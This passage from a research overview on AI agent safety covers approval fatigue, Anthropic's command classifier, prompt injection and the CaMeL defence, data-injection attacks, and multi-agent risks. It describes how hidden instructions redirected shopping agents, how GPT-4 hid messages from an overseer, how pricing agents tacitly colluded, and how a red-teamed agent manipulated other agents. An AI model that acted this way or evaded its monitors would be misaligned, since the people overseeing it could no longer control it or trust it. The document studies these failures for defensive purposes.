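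The calculations also assume that steps and runs fail independently, which they don't, because some tasks are much harder than others. If an agent never fails on half of its tasks and fails on 2% of the steps in the other half, it still gets 99% of steps right on average. It completes 57% of its 100-step tasks, more than the 37% expected if every step had the same independent 1% chance of failure, but a user with a hard task has only a 13% chance of success.

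The failure rate can also rise during a run. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) had agents plan trips over more than 50 steps without feedback, where standard benchmarks use 10 to 20. In another variant, the agents' tools sometimes returned errors or incomplete answers. In both variants the agents followed fewer of the rules, even though nobody was attacking them. Compliance fell more for explicit requirements, such as a budget, than for common-sense ones, so a plan could look sensible and still cost too much. This was a preliminary experiment in which a language model judged each step, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But even a modest rise matters. An agent that fails on 1% of its first 50 steps and 2% of the next 50 has a 22% chance of completing all 100, compared with 37% if the rate stays at 1%. A test that ended after 20 steps would not detect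 that rise.

Runs also depend on one another. A deployer might reach 30,000 runs by repeating 300 tasks 100 times each. If failures depend mostly on the task, those runs provide little more evidence than 300 would, and 300 clean runs rule out only a failure rate above about 1%. Copies of one model may also fail together. Shavit and colleagues imagine a company whose loan-approval chatbots fail 1% of the time, with a few employees to take over when they do. If a rare fault stopped all the chatbots at once, loan approvals would halt, and the company would have had little reason, from its everyday records, to keep more staff.

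### Why people stop reading approval requests

If tests can't rule out rare disasters, the deployer can require a person's approval before the agent does anything consequential. But the person needs enough context to understand each request, and has less time for each one as the number grows. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), presumably because most of the commands are routine. After 50 harmless requests, a programmer has learned that reading the next one is probably a waste of time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue".

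Anthropic's usage study, published in February 2026, shows how people supervise agents. It combined a random sample of 998,481 individual actions by customers' agents, across many kinds of work, with whole sessions from Claude Code. The study used Claude to classify why work stopped in 500,000 interruptions by users and 500,000 completed turns.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious tasks explain part of it. In the sample from customers' agents, humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on complex ones. Overall, 73% of actions appeared to involve a person in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions.

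Experienced users interrupted the agent more often, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they were actively monitoring it. Anthropic argues that oversight means being able to step in when it matters, not approving every action. That view is reasonable, but the interruptions are weak evidence that users were providing this kind of oversight. Someone who has turned off approvals has few other ways to correct the agent mid-task, so interruptions could rise even if people paid less attention. Also, none of the common reasons Anthropic lists for interrupting was clearly to prevent harm. In 32% of cases users were supplying missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

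A later experiment measured attention more directly. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a plainly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

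Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Fatigue therefore explains only part of the problem, since most testers approved the dangerous command even early on. The testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

This is a company's evidence for its own product, and there are reasons to expect a smaller difference in ordinary use. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a bad command. A classifier can also catch more dangerous commands just by blocking more commands overall. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier.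 But users chose their own mode, and cautious users may have chosen differently from careless ones. Still, the gap in the experiment is so large that, even with these objections, manually approving every command is unlikely to be a serious safeguard.

In response to these results, Anthropic made the classifier the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026, instead of asking users to approve each action. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. The classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. It also missed 7% of a set of artificial attacks by Apollo Research, a British safety company, even after Anthropic had used some of them to improve it.

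Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. This advice is easier to reconcile with the 13.6% if people have only a few important decisions to make. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work, but only 3% of single requests. They may reject plans over taste as well as safety, but they evidently read them. A deployer could therefore ask people to approve the plan and a few irreversible steps, and leave routine commands to software. Nobody has shown how to choose those steps reliably, which is the question Shavit and colleagues posed in 2023.

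### Judging a whole run

OpenAI found that its own controls allowed actions that were each acceptable but added up to an unacceptable result. A classifier that checks single commands can't solve this problem. Suppose an agent copies a customer list into a project folder for a test. Forty steps later, it publishes the folder to share some code. Both actions are normal, and a monitor can detect the harm in the second only if it also considers the first.

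Reading the whole trajectory is expensive. If each step adds the same amount of text and the monitor rereads everything after every step, then over 100 steps it reads

$$1 + 2 + \dots + 100 = 5{,}050$$

steps' worth of text, about 50 times the length of the run. Storing the results of earlier reading can reduce the cost. The monitor could also check only after every tenth step, which would cut the total to 550, but the agent could then take up to nine more actions before anyone noticed a problem. Shavit and colleagues estimated that even reading each output once with the same model could double the cost of running the agent. A smaller model is cheaper but may miss more, and they worried that competition on price would push companies towards less monitoring.

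The monitor also has to account for what the user wanted, because publishing the folder might have been the task. When Anthropic compared its two approval modes, it had a model grade each flagged session from 0 to 10 on the severity of the harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. This distinguishes a database deletion the user ordered from one the agent carried out on its own initiative. But the comparison covered only sessions that the safety systems had already flagged, so it can't show how many bad runs they missed. Measuring that would require another way to find bad runs, such as having people read a random sample of complete sessions. Users may not want that, because the sessions contain their private work.

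### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

Agent hijacking, which is missing from OpenAI's list, mostly takes the form of prompt injection. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise her inbox, and one of the emails contains an instruction to forward all her messages to a stranger. The scaffold adds the email to the same text that holds the user's request. It can put labels around the email, but the labels are also text, and nothing in the model's design guarantees that it will treat words under one label as commands and words under another only as information.

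*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers largely solved that problem by sending the command and the typed text to the database separately, but language models have no separate channel for instructions.

Developers can train a model to give less weight to instructions in documents, and this helps. But they can't train it to ignore all such instructions, because users often want an agent to follow a document, such as a program's installation guide. Whether the agent should obey an instruction depends on who wrote it and what the user asked for, and an attacker can write one that looks like a legitimate instruction.

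Recent models resist these attacks much better than Willison's description might suggest. Anthropic paid a company called Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models with the automatic classifier, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the equivalent safeguard in Codex. OpenAI released a new version of its safeguard shortly afterwards. Zero successes in 720 independent attempts would rule out a success rate above about 0.4%, but if the outcome depends mostly on the scenario, there were in effect only 72 attempts, which rule out only a rate above about 4%.

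Willison argues that stopping 99% of attacks is not enough in security, because an attacker will look for the 1% that gets through. The latest Claude models without the classifier let through an average of 0.09% of the attacks in the same test. If an attacker sent 1,000 different messages, each with a 0.09% chance of success, there would be a 59% chance that at least one succeeded. Attackers can also study a defence and adapt to it, which a fixed set of scenarios does not capture. A low failure rate therefore protects better against accidents than against someone who can keep trying.

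### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

CaMeL, a design published in 2025 by researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, tries to guarantee security rather than just make successful attacks less likely. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models. A privileged model uses the tools and never sees untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. This prevents instructions in an email from directly controlling the agent. But if the quarantined model has to find Bob's address in an email, an attacker can still trick it into returning the wrong address, and the agent will send Bob's document to the attacker.

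CaMeL adds a way to track where each piece of data came from. Suppose a user writes, "Find Bob's address in my last email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting."

1. The privileged model sees only this request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that fetches the last email, extracts an address from it and sends the reminder to that address.
2. A special interpreter, the software that carries out the program, fetches the email and stores it as a variable. The privileged model never sees the contents.
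3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. It has to answer in the format of an email address, so it can't pass on a paragraph of instructions.
4. The interpreter attaches tags, called capabilities, to each value. They record its source and who may read it. The address came from the email, so it counts as untrusted too.
5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. Here the policy allows the agent to fetch email at any time but to send it only to trusted recipients. If the address is unknown, the interpreter can stop and ask the user.

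If the email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox, the inbox isn't forwarded, because the program has no step for forwarding and the email can't add one. Security researchers call this control-flow integrity. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, define it for agents as following only a plan determined by the user's instructions and other trusted information. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the plan the agent takes, but it can't create a new branch. This guarantee doesn't depend on either model recognising an attack. But it doesn't ensure that the data is accurate, so an email with the wrong meeting time would still lead to a wrong reminder.

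The main benchmark for these defences is AgentDojo, which simulates email, banking, travel planning and similar services. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's prompt-injection attacks while completing a comparable share of the tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom worked on CaMeL, extended the benchmark to systems of several agents. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it. The researchers ran CaMeL without any security policies, so this result comes from separating the plan from the data. CaMeL's guarantee for single agents doesn't automatically extend to a group.

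That separation works much less well against attackers who supply false data rather than instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that such attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time with no defence and 25.0% of the time against CaMeL without policies. Adding policies and normal data tracking lowered the success rate only to 23.1%, while a strict version of the tracking lowered it to zero.

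The strict version also tracks indirect influence. Suppose a program sends a message to the manager if an email is a complaint and to the sales team otherwise. Both addresses are trusted, but the email determines which one receives the message. Normal tracking would treat the chosen address as trusted, while strict tracking would mark it as untrusted because untrusted text led to the choice. This closes a gap, but probably also makes the interpreter stop more legitimate actions.

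Someone also has to write the policies, and complete ones are hard to write for real settings. The CaMeL paper acknowledges this burden and says that prompt injection is not fully solved. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking through such policies himself. Policies that are too loose let attacks through, while ones that are too strict make the system keep asking the user for permission, which the experiment with the testers suggests most people will just grant.

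CaMeL also needs more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, on the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output text as an undefended agent. The paper proposes a defence that needs less computing, but that defence relies on a model to clean up the untrusted text and so can't offer the same guarantee. The loss in completed tasks seems to be shrinking. In tests with five models, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their multi-agent version of CaMeL tended to reduce usefulness less with more capable models, and only modestly with the strongest.

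CaMeL's design has another limitation that better models may not remove. The privileged model has to write its plan without seeing the data, but agents are useful largely because they change their plans when they see something unexpected. A coding agent, for example, reads an error message, opens the file it mentions, finds a different problem there and tries something new. A program written in advance can contain loops and branches only for the surprises its author foresaw. If a user says, "Do whatever my manager asks for in her last email," the email has to determine the plan. CaMeL can do this only if someone decides to trust the manager's emails, and then anyone who gets into her account can give the agent orders.

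Researchers at several companies that build agents have accepted this trade-off. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, whose 11 authors come from organisations including IBM, Google, Microsoft and ETH Zurich, recommends designs that deliberately prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks (described in Willison, 2025). It says general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer "meaningful and reliable safety guarantees" while agents and their defences rely on current language models (quoted in Conffab, 2025). A travel agent that can only search for flights and hold a seat could come with such guarantees, but the automated researcher that OpenAI wants to build would have to read whatever it finds and decide for itself what to do next.

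## Safety when many agents interact

CaMeL and most of the other safeguards described so far protect one agent at a time. But agents belonging to different people are beginning to interact, and a group of agents can do harm even if each one does what its owner wants. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the charity Cooperative AI Foundation, describes this problem. Companies and academics collaborate unusually closely on it. Seven of the report's 44 authors list Google DeepMind as an affiliation, one lists Anthropic and one lists Meta, while most of the rest come from universities and non-profit institutes. Authorship did not require agreement with every claim, so the list suggests a shared interest in the problem more than a consensus about it.

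### How two obedient agents can raise prices

Suppose two online shops sell the same lamp, which costs each of them $6. Every day 100 customers buy one. If the prices are equal, each shop gets half of the customers, and if they differ, the cheaper shop gets 90. Each owner has an agent that sets the price every morning at either $9 or $10. Both agents have instructions to earn as much as possible over the year and never contact the competitor. The table gives each shop's daily profit.

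| | Shop B charges $9 | Shop B charges $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Shop A charges $9 | A earns $150, B earns $150 | A earns $270, B earns $40 |
| Shop A charges $10 | A earns $40, B earns $270 | A earns $200, B earns $200 |

If the agents considered only today's profit, both would charge $9, because that earns more whatever the other shop charges. But each agent has learned from past prices that the other shop matches any cut the next morning. A cut therefore earns $270 on the first day and $150 a day after that, which comes to $570 over three days, compared with $600 for staying at $10. So both agents stay at $10, without disobeying their owners, lying or sending each other a message, and customers pay a total of $100 a day more.

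Testing the agents separately might not reveal that they help to keep prices high. If a developer tested one of them against a competitor that always charged $10, the agent would cut its price to $9 and appear to compete keenly. If an agent that helps to keep prices high counts as unsafe even before it meets the others, then nobody can establish that an agent is safe without knowing which other agents it will meet.

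Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that agents built on language models quickly reached supracompetitive prices, meaning prices above the competitive level, in simulated markets. The agents' reasoning about the risk of starting a price war was part of the cause. Small, harmless-looking changes to the wording of the instructions greatly affected how far prices rose, so an owner could cause this unintentionally. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several products in a simulated market divided the market between them instead. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) calls such outcomes "autonomous algorithmic collusion" when no human designed the system to collude.

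Some evidence also comes from real markets, though it involves simpler software. Many German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms from 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite a study by Assad and others which found that adoption raised margins, the gap between the retail and wholesale price, by 9% across all markets with some competition and by 28% where two stations competed (from 10 cents a litre to 12.8, for example). Margins can rise for other reasons, but the larger effect between pairs of competitors is what one would expect if the algorithms had learned not to undercut each other.

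### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways a group of agents can fail, based on the agents' objectives and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents have the same goal but choose actions that don't fit together. In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of GPT-3.5 on different driving conventions. One learned the American rule of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and the other learned the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Each rule is sensible in its own country, but together the copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

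Conflict happens when agents with different but partly compatible goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. If everybody's assistant does this, hardly anyone can book a table, although each assistant has served its user faithfully. They also cite GovSim, a test by Piatti and colleagues in which groups of agents share a resource, such as the fish in a lake. The best of 15 language models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases.

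Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, as in the example of the two shops. It usually involves agents with different owners, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were all OpenAI's, and they helped one another in ways the company had not intended. Collusion could also defeat some safeguards in which one AI system monitors another. In an experiment by Motwani and colleagues, GPT-4 hid messages in ordinary-looking text, and in 26% of attempts the message reached another model without an equally capable overseer detecting it.

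Better models will probably miscoordinate less, because they are better at communicating and at predicting what others will do. But conflict and collusion may get worse, since they can result from agents pursuing their goals competently. Training agents to be more cooperative would not be enough. An agent that holds back as long as the others do helps preserve the fish in a shared lake, but the same habit among sellers' agents keeps the price of lamps high. Whether the habit is good depends on who else is affected, and those people may not have an agent in the negotiation.

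### A simulated market at Microsoft

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes an artificial market that Microsoft built to study agents that buy and sell. Each customer had an assistant agent, and each business had a service agent. An assistant could search for businesses, ask them questions, receive offers and pay. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented, and the researchers ran each experiment five times. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in one set of experiments and building contractors in another.

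A typical customer wanted a particular dish at a place with outdoor seating and live music. The researchers scored each purchase by the formula

$$U = V \times F - P$$

where $P$ is the price paid, $V$ is what a suitable purchase is worth to the customer, and $F$ is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. They set $V$ at twice the average price of the items. If a dish costs $11 on average, a customer who gets it for $10 with everything else she asked for scores $22 − $10 = $12. If the restaurant has no outdoor seating, she scores −$10.

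When the assistants received the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total score. They scored lower when they had to search for themselves, though the leading models still beat a strategy of buying from the cheapest business with the right menu. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the total score fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they found.

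The assistants also strongly favoured the business that made the first offer. Depending on the model, they accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and almost never accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed, although the smallest advantage, with GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, was 4.5-fold (60% against 13.3%). A customer loses nothing by taking the first of several equally good offers, but if most assistants behave this way, a restaurant gains more from answering a second sooner than from cooking better food, and customers as a whole end up with worse choices. A test of a single purchase would not reveal this effect, because the customer would be satisfied.

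The researchers also let businesses cheat with fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors, or hidden instructions to the assistants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but the hidden instructions often made GPT-4o and two small open models send every payment to the cheating business. In a market where agents have many owners, a careful business can therefore lose its customers because of a weakness in agents it doesn't control.

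Magentic Marketplace shows what can happen when agents represent people with opposing interests, and because the researchers knew every customer's needs, they could measure the loss exactly. However, one team designed both sides of the market and how they communicated. The agents had no earlier dealings to learn from, so the experiment could not show whether sellers would learn to keep prices high, as the two lamp shops did. It also could not show how the agents' owners would respond. A real restaurant that lost business to faster competitors would change its agent, and customers might abandon an assistant that always took the first offer. The models are at least a year old, so the percentages may no longer hold.

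### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), by an academic team led from Northeastern University, studied fewer agents in a much less orderly setting. The team set up six agents in OpenClaw, the open-source scaffold that Kirgis and colleagues also used. Four ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual computer and long-term memory, and the agents communicated through email and the chat service Discord. They could run commands without restrictions on their tools and rewrite their own instructions. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

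The team found at least ten significant security breaches. In one case, a researcher persuaded Ash, an agent belonging to someone else, to help write a "constitution" for the chat server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, and the researcher later edited the document to add "holidays" with special rules. On "Agents' Security Test Day", Ash tried to get other agents to shut down, and sent a manipulative email to one called Flux. It also gave the link to another agent, Jarvis, without being asked. An attacker who manipulated one agent could therefore reach others through it.

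Agents also sometimes made each other safer. An agent called Doug taught another, Mira, to download research papers, and together they worked out why his method failed on her computer. In a separate exchange, one of the two warned that the other was giving in to a researcher's manipulation, and they agreed on a safety policy. Another test used a fake system announcement with hidden instructions, meant to spread from agent to agent like a computer worm. The agent that was supposed to publish it decoded the instructions and refused.

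Shapira and colleagues wanted to find out which failures are possible, not how often they happen. One successful attack is enough to show that a weakness exists, but ten breaches by 20 people who were trying to cause them are a poor guide to how often failures happen in ordinary use. People also started most of the agents' actions, and scheduled tasks often failed to run, so the study is weak evidence about what large groups of agents would do if left alone.

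It had real computers and human attackers, which Microsoft's simulation lacked, but the agents' owners were not competing for anything. Doug and Mira had the same owner, so their cooperation doesn't show that agents with rival owners would help each other.

The study came closest to an encounter between strangers' agents by accident. A researcher asked Ash to keep a made-up password secret and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its own email set-up with the researcher's approval, but the message remained on the mail provider's website. Ash later wrote about this on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Someone outside the project then told the team that another agent had put Ash on an "arrests" list for stealing the password. The accusation was false, but if shops' agents used such lists to decide whom to serve, Ash's owner could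 lose access to those shops without knowing why.

### The funding call of June 2026

On 11 June 2026, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA invited researchers to apply for up to $10 million in grants for work on groups of agents with different owners. Schmidt Sciences is a philanthropic organisation, and ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, funds research for the British government. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, also supports the call. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) lists four areas.

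- Sandboxes and testbeds are realistic environments in which different teams can repeat the same experiment, such as virtual marketplaces or work that passes between several organisations. A version of Microsoft's market in which sellers remember yesterday's prices would fit here.
- The science of agent networks is the study of how a group acquires abilities that its members lack, and how it becomes unstable. For example, researchers could measure how many sellers in a market have to use similar agents before prices rise.
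- Agent infrastructure means the protocols that let agents prove who they are, build a reputation and make binding commitments. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher took control of Ash simply by using its owner's display name in a new private chat, which a reliable identity check would have prevented.
- Oversight and control covers ways to monitor agents already in use and limit the harm they do together. For the two lamp shops, this would mean detecting the high prices and deciding what to do when neither agent has broken a rule.

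The grants fund projects of one to two years and come in two sizes, up to $300,000 and $300,000 to $1 million. The whole fund would pay for only ten grants of the maximum size. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, universities and non-profit organisations must lead the projects, but companies can join as partners. Applications closed in August. The funders expected to name the recipients in autumn 2026 but do not appear to have announced any yet.

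### Why companies and academics agree on this agenda

One explanation is that no company can solve the problem by itself, as Google DeepMind says in its announcement. Part of the difficulty is that no company can see all the agents. If one lamp shop's agent runs on Anthropic's model and the other's on OpenAI's, each company has at most half of the evidence. But universities can see even less, so this is a better reason for companies to share records with one another than to fund academics. The terms of the call don't mention access to company records.

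The other part of the explanation is incentives, and the evidence for it is stronger. Suppose Anthropic trained its pricing agents always to charge $9. Once the other shop matched that price, Anthropic's customer would earn $150 a day instead of $200, and might well switch to a different company's agent. Lamp buyers would benefit at the expense of Anthropic and its customer. Identity checks have a related problem, because they are of little use until most other companies adopt them. The funders chose their criteria with such cases in mind. Applicants must show a "market, coordination, or incentive failure" that makes commercial interests unlikely to solve their problem.

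A less flattering explanation is that companies keep the research that matters to their products and hand outsiders the rest. The same criterion fits this explanation, and so does the current market. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* acknowledges that in most current cases a single party runs all the agents, so research on agents with different owners is largely about products that companies have yet to sell. In explaining why it gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI also said that outside teams can pursue ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organisation's roadmap", as reported in Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

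However, much of the agenda is close to products. Bansal and colleagues note that Google has launched a protocol for communication between agents and, with more than 60 organisations including Mastercard and PayPal, another for payments by agents. Research on identity and commitments could expose flaws in such systems. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) cites a blueprint that Anthropic publishes for building shopping and merchant agents. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all supported the study by Fish and colleagues, which may have affected its independence, but its results are unfavourable to anyone who sells pricing agents. Microsoft did its research on markets in-house.

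OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project is also evidence against the idea that companies give outsiders only remote problems. The project, which has more than £27 million in total, funds research on alignment in general, and every developer needs aligned models.

The less flattering explanation is therefore probably right that companies leave some problems to others, but it misidentifies them. They are the problems that would not be profitable to solve, even when they concern a product already on sale. Protocols are a partial exception, since Google has a commercial reason to make its payment system secure. Google may still want outsiders to test such systems, because competitors are more likely to trust a protocol if others also vouch for it.

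The list of awards will be a better test of the argument that companies are keeping outsiders away from their products. That argument will be hard to make if most of the money goes to work on existing protocols and marketplaces, and more convincing if it goes mainly to theories about distant future networks.

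## Where company and academic research overlap and where they differ

The companies and universities involved in the June funding call agree that groups of agents need study, but they may differ in their methods, data and reasons for studying them.

### Four kinds of overlap

Anthropic ran an experiment with hired testers to find out whether people notice a dangerous approval request. A university team could study the same question by showing requests to 40 students and tracking their eye movements.

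- The teams share a topic if they want to know the same thing, as they do here.
- They share a method if they look for the answer in the same way. Anthropic slipped in a dangerous command and counted rejections, while the university measures how long people look, so the methods differ.
- They share evidence if they draw on the same kind of observation. Both teams observe people in an artificial setting, but Anthropic can also examine records of real sessions.
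- They share a purpose if they want the answer for the same use. Anthropic had to choose a default setting for a product, while the university might want a theory of attention that also applies to pilots.

If the students also overlook dangerous requests, Anthropic's result is less likely to be a quirk of its experiment, because the second team used a different method. Agreement would be much weaker evidence if the university had copied the experiment and scored it with Anthropic's classifier. A different purpose suggests where to look for bias, though it doesn't make a result wrong. Purpose is the hardest of the four to observe, because papers describe what researchers did but not always why.

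### What companies and universities publish

*Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026) compared the publications of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with those of six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington). The journal article appeared in 2026, but its data end in March 2025. The detailed counts below come from its 2025 preprint.

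The researchers collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, mostly from an open database, by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "language model" and "GPT". They kept those that also contained a broad safety word, such as "risk", "evaluation" or "trust". They then used an OpenAI model to judge whether each remaining paper was really about safety or reliability, which left 1,178. They also used a model to sort each of these into one of eight categories, based only on the title and abstract.

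Many papers have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half the paper and half its citations. By this count, the universities produced more papers on generative AI (3,578 against 1,527), but other researchers cited the companies' papers more often (119,845 times against 78,858). On safety and reliability alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the six universities. The companies' most cited safety work was about alignment and testing, while ethics and bias were much more prominent in the universities' work.

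Citations measure influence better than quality, and a few papers can dominate the totals. The data seem to omit one OpenAI paper with 13,000 citations. Including it would have raised the company's total of 17,709 by almost three-quarters.

Strauss and colleagues also report that only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers deal with high-stakes issues in deployed AI. These are shares of all the papers on generative AI, not of the 1,178 on safety, and they come from a separate keyword search. The percentages in the table are calculated from the preprint's counts.

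| Subject of the keywords | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations and coding errors | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Effects on behaviour, such as persuasion | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) |
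| Disclosure and auditing | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) |
| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |

The gap comes mainly from medicine, misinformation and finance. Companies devoted about twice as large a share of their papers to accuracy as universities did. This pattern fits the view that commercial incentives shape company research, since a customer who gets wrong answers may leave, while misinformation often harms people who aren't customers. But some of the counts are so small that a few papers could change the pattern.

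The keyword search is also crude because it counts papers that only touch on a field. The model classified only 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical papers as safety research. The preprint also gives lower totals, after dividing the credit, of 1,272 company papers and 3,140 university papers. With those totals, the 4% and 6% would become about 5% and 7%. Either way, both groups published little on these subjects, and the difference between them is small.

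Universities also did most of their testing before deployment. Strauss and colleagues used two AI models to review the papers on testing and found that only about 15% to 35% dealt substantively with deployed systems. The share was similar for companies and universities. Restricted access to company data probably explains part of the universities' low share. Companies have the data, so their low share must have another cause. They may study deployed systems without publishing the results.

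The study provides very little evidence about agents. It has a category for agentic and multi-agent safety, and Strauss and colleagues call such research "notably absent" from company output. But each paper could go into only one category, so the model might have put a paper on CaMeL, for example, under privacy and security. The data exclude system cards, where companies report many of their tests, and they end before most of the agent research covered in this reference appeared.

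### What products use and what papers propose

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) of the University of California, Los Angeles, examined 59 papers, 21 agent products and 26 security plugins as of April 2026. They sorted the ways a person can take part in an agent's security decisions into five mechanisms.

| Mechanism | What the person does | Papers | Products | Plugins |
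|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope configuration | Sets which files, tools and networks the agent can reach | 4 | 16 | 6 |
| Runtime approval | Accepts or rejects an action before it happens | 5 | 15 | 4 |
| Policy specification | Writes rules for the agent to follow | 13 | 14 | 8 |
| Trust labelling | Marks data or tools as trusted or untrusted | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Intent anchoring | Only describes the task, and software checks each action against the description | 5 | 0 | 0 |

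Wang and colleagues' table lists 13 papers on policy specification, as many as on intent anchoring and trust labelling combined, and their appendix calls policy specification the category most represented in academia. This contradicts their abstract, which calls intent anchoring and trust labelling the categories "most heavily studied in academia". The table also lists no more papers on intent anchoring than on runtime approval, which most products use.

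Wang and colleagues may have meant a broader trend, because they also say that academic research mostly pursues fully automatic defences. That could be true, but their data can't show it because they excluded defences in which no person takes part. The data do support the narrower claim that researchers had published 13 designs in two categories that, by their count, no product used, while scope configuration and runtime approval had only nine papers between them despite being in most products.

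Companies and academics both work on policy specification, but they make different trade-offs between reliable enforcement and ease of use. By Wang and colleagues' count, seven of the 13 papers propose software that enforces the rules independently of the model, often with rules in a specialised language. In five of the 14 products, at least some rules are ordinary sentences in a file that the model reads and is supposed to obey. If a user writes "never touch the production database", a prompt injection might cause the model to ignore the sentence, but it couldn't stop a separate enforcement program from blocking the connection. However, most users can write such a sentence, while very few could write the program's rules.

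### Whether adoption shows that a mechanism works

Wang and colleagues treat the products as a "natural experiment" that supports human participation. Their argument has three premises.

1. Companies and open-source groups built 21 products independently, and all of them kept people involved in security decisions.
2. None of the products adopted intent anchoring.
3. The developers made these choices because experience showed them what was reliable.

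They conclude that human participation is more reliable than current automatic methods.

The third premise is the weakest. A permission prompt is easy to build and familiar to phone users, while a second model that checks every action uses extra computing power. Developers can also copy each other's products, so 21 similar designs may reflect far fewer than 21 independent decisions. A natural experiment would have to compare outcomes, such as harmful actions per thousand sessions in products with and without approvals.

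Wang and colleagues' own paper gives reasons to doubt the inference. It says that approval prompts turn users into "OK-button machines", so a nearly universal mechanism can still work badly. It also recommends RTBAS, a published design that asks for approval only when an action looks risky. In controlled experiments, RTBAS stopped every targeted attack and reduced the agent's usefulness by only 2%. No product had adopted it, however, which would count against RTBAS if lack of adoption showed that a design was poor.

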